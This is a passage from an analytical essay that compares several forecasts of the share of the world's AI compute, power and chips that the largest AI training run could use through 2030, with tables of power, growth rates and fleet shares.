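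The 33% and the 80% are also hard to reconcile. The 33% counts all of Google's own chips from the two latest generations, including those that ran its search and advertising systems or that cloud customers rented. To put 80% of them on one run, Google would have had to suspend much of its business for months.

### The power estimate with a smaller share

Epoch AI calculated its figure of 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2030 by subtracting other computing from total US data center capacity. US data centers had about 40 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, and at 15% growth a year they would have about 90 in 2030. Epoch AI expected websites, ordinary cloud computing and other non-AI uses to need 60 of those. The company with 33% of the remaining 30 would have about 10 gigawatts.

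According to the same forecast, a 2030 run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size that would continue the historical trend, would need 6 gigawatts of power. The run would use 5,000 times as much computation as Llama 3.1 405B, whose training drew 27 megawatts, including cooling. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double their efficiency again, and the run to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's.

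The leading company would therefore have to use about 60% of its fleet for the run. The table shows how much power the run would get if the company used other shares of its fleet, under Epoch AI's forecast of 30 gigawatts and a newer forecast of 50 gigawatts.

| Share of the company's fleet | Where the share comes from | Power with 30 GW of AI capacity | Power with 50 GW of AI capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
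| 80% | The 2024 forecast | 7.9 GW | 13.2 GW |
| 30% | GPT-4.5 at OpenAI | 3.0 GW | 5.0 GW |
| 14% | GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI | 1.4 GW | 2.3 GW |
| 9% | Google, counting all its AI chips | 0.9 GW | 1.5 GW |

With 30 gigawatts and the same share as GPT-4.5, the run would reach about 10²⁹ FLOP, half the intended size. With Astra's share, it would reach less than a quarter of the intended size.

In the 2024 forecast, AI power capacity grows 47% a year and chips become 28% more efficient each year, so a training run whose share and length stay constant grows 1.9-fold a year. At that pace, a developer short of power would reach the run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP about a year late with GPT-4.5's share and more than two years late with Astra's.

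The 50-gigawatt figure comes from Epoch AI's 2025 forecast of model counts, which cites estimates centered on 100 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide by 2030, with about half in the United States. Raising the figure from 30 gigawatts to 50 multiplies the run's power by 1.7, but lowering the fleet share from 80% to 30% divides it by 2.7. Together, the two corrections reduce the run's power from 8 gigawatts to 5.

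The supply could easily turn out larger or smaller. The same forecast cites a report by RAND, a research organization, that collected projections ranging from 45 to 327 gigawatts worldwide. If half of that were in the United States, a run with GPT-4.5's share would get between 2 and 16 gigawatts.

More recent chip counts suggest that 100 gigawatts is low. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's ratio of computing power to electricity, they needed 17 to 18 gigawatts, or about 21 with cooling. *AI in 2030* projected that AI's power use would grow 1.5-fold to twofold a year. Four years of such growth would bring the total to between 105 and 335 gigawatts by the end of 2029.

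If half of this capacity is in the United States, the middle of the range is about 94 gigawatts. A run with GPT-4.5's share would get about 9 gigawatts, slightly more than in the original forecast. A run with Astra's share would get about 4, still too little for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. So faster growth in power can make up for a fleet share as low as 30%, but probably not 14%.

OpenAI's plans are more ambitious than any of these totals suggest. According to Epoch AI, the company forecasts internally that its data centers will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Even 10 gigawatts would match the 2024 forecast for the leading company in 2030, though OpenAI may not build everything on time. Dean also expected the United States to have 50 gigawatts of AI capacity by the end of 2027, but in a scenario of very fast AI progress.

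The length of the run matters as much as its share. Epoch AI's figure of 6 gigawatts is based on a run of about seven months, three times as long as Llama's 72 days. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. If the 2030 run took only 72 days, it would need 17 gigawatts, which is more than even an 80% share provides in the table.

Epoch AI applied the same range of shares to chip production, which had more spare capacity. It estimated that chip factories could support a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Replacing the 80% share with GPT-4.5's 30% lowers this to 3.4 × 10²⁹, and using Astra's 14% lowers it to 1.6 × 10²⁹. Chip supply could therefore still support a run of about the intended size.

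### How fast could the share grow from 2.5%?

Multiplying each company's share of the world's chips by its fleet share gives results close to the 2.5%. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, so a fleet share of 9% would put its largest run at about 2.3% of the world's capacity. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the chips in operation, so fleet shares of 14% to 30% would put its largest run at 1.4% to 4.5%. The 26% is much higher mainly because it combines Google's size with a fleet share more suited to a laboratory with few customers.

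*AI in 2030* points out that runs have room to grow faster than total capacity because they start from such a small share. It expected training compute to grow four- to fivefold a year and installed capacity 2.3-fold. If the length and efficiency of runs stay the same, the time until the share reaches a given level is:

years = ln(target share ÷ 2.5%) ÷ ln(growth of runs ÷ growth of capacity)

The table starts in September 2025, when Epoch AI published the report, and assumes that runs grow 4.5-fold a year.

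| Yearly growth of world capacity | Share reaches 26% | Share reaches 100% | Share in September 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | After 3.5 years, in early 2029 | After 5.5 years, in early 2031 | 72% |
| Threefold, as in 2025 | After 5.8 years, in mid-2031 | After 9.1 years, in late 2034 | 19% |

No run will use every AI chip in the world, so the growth rates in the first row can't both last much beyond 2030. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the rates. If capacity grew 2.3-fold a year, the share would reach 26% in 3.0 years if runs grew fivefold a year, but in 4.2 years if they grew fourfold.

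Longer runs would slow the rise, because they need fewer chips for the same amount of compute. If run lengths kept growing 1.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for frontier language models since 2020, the combined speed of the chips on the largest run would have to grow only 3.2-fold a year. If capacity grew 2.3-fold a year, the share would then take seven years to reach 26%. If capacity tripled each year, the share would rise only from 2.5% to 3.5% in five years.

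Run lengths can't grow like this for long if nine months is the practical limit. Going from two months to nine gives a developer 4.5 times as much compute from the same chips. That one-time gain postpones every date in the first row of the table by 2.2 years and every date in the second row by 3.7 years.

Better utilization has a similar effect. If developers doubled the useful work they got from each chip, they would gain one year if capacity grew 2.3-fold and 1.7 years if it tripled. Less precise number formats could provide that doubling, since an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Reinforcement learning has the opposite effect because it lowers average utilization.

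Past growth suggests these effects have been large. According to *AI in 2030*, the leading training clusters have grown at about the same rate as total installed capacity. If so, the largest cluster's share of the world's chips has hardly changed, and training runs have grown faster than capacity because developers trained for longer and used their chips better.

The report's power figures imply a much smaller share in 2030 than the 72% in the table. The power used by frontier runs has grown 2.1-fold a year, compared with 1.5-fold to twofold for AI as a whole. Five years of growth at these rates would raise a run's share from 2.5% to between 3% and 13%. Epoch AI also projected that the largest run would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, or about 10% of the 100 gigawatts it expected for AI worldwide. The power figures are a better guide than the 72% to how many chips a run will occupy, because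 they exclude the compute developers gain by training for longer.

### The share in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Dean's forecast supplies its compute figures, including the size of five training runs by a fictional leading company. For each run, Dean multiplied the world's AI compute by the company's share and by the fraction of that share the company uses for training.

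| Run | Period | Company's share of the world's AI compute | Part used for training | Run's share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 6% | 40% | 2.4% |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 14% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 16% | 24% | 3.8% |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 18% | 20% | 3.6% |

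The largest training run's share of the world's compute rises at first because the company gets a larger part of the world's chips. It falls in 2027 because AI agents are doing the research by then and need compute for experiments. Dean projects that experiments will grow from 4% of the company's compute in 2024 to 35% at the end of 2027. The company also stops large pre-training runs in 2027 and keeps improving the model it trained in 2026.

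Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess, and the 40% looks too high even for 2024. To support it, Dean described OpenAI using 100,000 H100s for four months of pre-training and another 2.5 months of reinforcement learning, which comes to 650,000 chip-months. But Dean also estimated that OpenAI had an average of 250,000 H100s that year, or 3 million chip-months, so the two jobs account for only 22% of the total. The 4% for experiments seems far too low, given that OpenAI spent billions of dollars on R&D compute outside its final runs.

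The forecast was more accurate about the supply of chips than about how many one run would use. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that chip makers had sold about 20 million. In the forecast, Agent-1's training run uses about 650,000 H100-equivalents, but OpenAI's run for Astra, which probably took place slightly later, used about 250,000 if its chips were Blackwells.

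### Two forecasts of how many models there will be

In the median scenario of Epoch AI's forecast of model counts, the largest training run uses about 20% of the training compute for all notable models. This share is a result of the forecast, not an assumption. Epoch AI projects the largest run from the trend in investment, which leads to a $200 billion cluster in 2030, and then estimates how many smaller models other developers will train.

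An earlier version of Epoch AI's median scenario had a $300 billion cluster in 2030, but the training runs together needed more power than Epoch AI thought plausible, so it lowered the figure to $200 billion. In the final version, training needs about 50 gigawatts, half of the 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected for AI worldwide. The largest run uses 20% of the training compute, or 10% of the year's AI compute. Epoch AI expected the largest runs to grow from about 100 days in 2025 to about six months in 2030, so the largest run in 2030 would use about 20% of the chips while it lasts.

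The projection that the largest run will get 10% of the world's AI compute in 2030 assumes that training runs for notable models will get half of all AI compute, leaving the other half for serving, experiments and everything else. OpenAI's final runs took only about 7% of its compute spending in 2024. If final runs took the same share worldwide in 2030, the largest would get 1.4% of the year's compute.

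Kumar and Manning assume that the largest model gets between 5% and 50% of the compute used to train released models. For 2025 to 2028, they draw the share from a distribution centered on about 16%. They favor low values because they expect more developers to train models at the frontier. With a 50% share, at most two developers could train at that scale, while a 5% share would allow up to 20.

Past shares are little help in predicting where in the range the 2030 share will fall. In 2018, the image-recognition model ResNet-101 used about 78% of the recorded training compute, a value Kumar and Manning excluded as an outlier. Google's Gemini Ultra used about 37% in 2023. These percentages are probably slightly too high, because the database they come from leaves out many smaller models.

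The largest model's share of all AI compute is the 16% multiplied by the share of compute that goes to training released models. Kumar and Manning assume the latter is 30% for 2027 and 2028, so the largest model would get about 5% of all AI compute. They note that public estimates vary widely. In GATE, an economic model by Epoch AI, 70% of compute goes to training in 2028, which would raise the largest model's share to 11%.

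The forecasts also draw on one another. Kumar and Manning took their 40% figure for training in 2025 and 2026 from Dean's work, and Dean compared the chip counts behind *AI 2027* with those in Epoch AI's 2024 forecast. Agreement between two of these forecasts on a similar share is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates would be.

Projections that assume similar shares can still differ on the size of training runs. In *AI 2027*, the leading company finishes a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in March 2027, but Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for the end of that year contains no model above 10²⁸ FLOP.

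### The assumptions side by side

The last column converts each share into a rough share of the world's AI compute. For the 2024 forecast, the conversion assumes the United States has half of the world's AI capacity.

| Projection | Largest run's share | Denominator | Period | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 forecast | 26% (16% to 40%) | Power capacity of US AI data centers | 2030 | 13% while the run lasts |
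| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030*, current share | 2.5% | The world's installed AI computing capacity | 2025 | 2.5% while the run lasts |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030*, power projection | 10% (calculated) | Expected power capacity of the world's AI data centers | 2030 | 10% while the run lasts |
| Dean, *AI 2027* | 20% to 40% | The leading company's compute during the run | 2024 to 2027 | 2.4% to 5% while the run lasts |
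| Epoch AI, model counts | 20% | Compute used to train all notable models in a year | 2030 | 10% of the year's compute |
| Kumar and Manning | 5% to 50% | Compute used to train all released models in a year | 2027 and 2028 | 1.5% to 15% of the year's compute |

*AI 2027* and *AI in 2030* project runs of nearly the same relative size. In *AI 2027*, Dean's Agent-0 uses 40% of its developer's compute, which is 2.4% of the world's. *AI in 2030* gives 2.5% as a share of the world's compute. The 20% in the model counts forecasts more concentration than Dean's 40%, because its denominator includes every developer.

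### When the leading laboratories run out of room

A training run's share of the world's compute can grow because its developer gets a larger share of the world's chips or uses a larger share of its own chips on the run. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that a developer's share of the world's chips can keep growing for only a few more years.

It estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power each year while the world's stock tripled. If two developers start with a combined 20% and grow at OpenAI's rate while the world's stock keeps tripling, their share rises by a third each year and reaches roughly 80% within five years. The five largest AI developers together probably had a little under half of the world's compute, so they would reach 80% in about two years if they all grew that fast.

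Until then, the leaders can grow quickly even if chip production doesn't speed up, by taking capacity that other companies would have used. Epoch AI cautions that this may be difficult and expensive. Cloud customers have reserved much of the remaining capacity under long contracts. A developer can sometimes buy out those contracts or, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1, rent computers that a competitor had been using.

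Once the leaders use most of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculated that fourfold annual growth would then require AI capital spending to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. It expected this spending to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow this fast only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy.

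Models could still get larger if compute grew more slowly. Even if spending stayed constant, companies would add new chips to their existing ones for several years, and each generation would be faster. But a developer would have to divert chips from its experiments and customers to keep its largest run growing 4.5-fold a year.

The 33% in the 2024 forecast was the share of the world's AI chips that Google owned, and no single laboratory used nearly as much at the end of 2025. If OpenAI started from 12.5% and its computing power kept growing a third faster than the world's, it would reach 33% in the spring of 2029. The figure is therefore a reasonable guess for a leading laboratory's share in 2030, even though Epoch AI derived it from a company that uses its chips for many other things.

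The 80% figure remains hard to justify. If OpenAI and Anthropic eventually each held 40% of the world's compute, a run using the same share of its developer's fleet as Astra would take about 6% of the world's compute, and one using the same share as GPT-4.5 would take 12%. To reach 26%, either company would have to put 65% of its chips on one run while the two companies were serving most of the world's AI customers.
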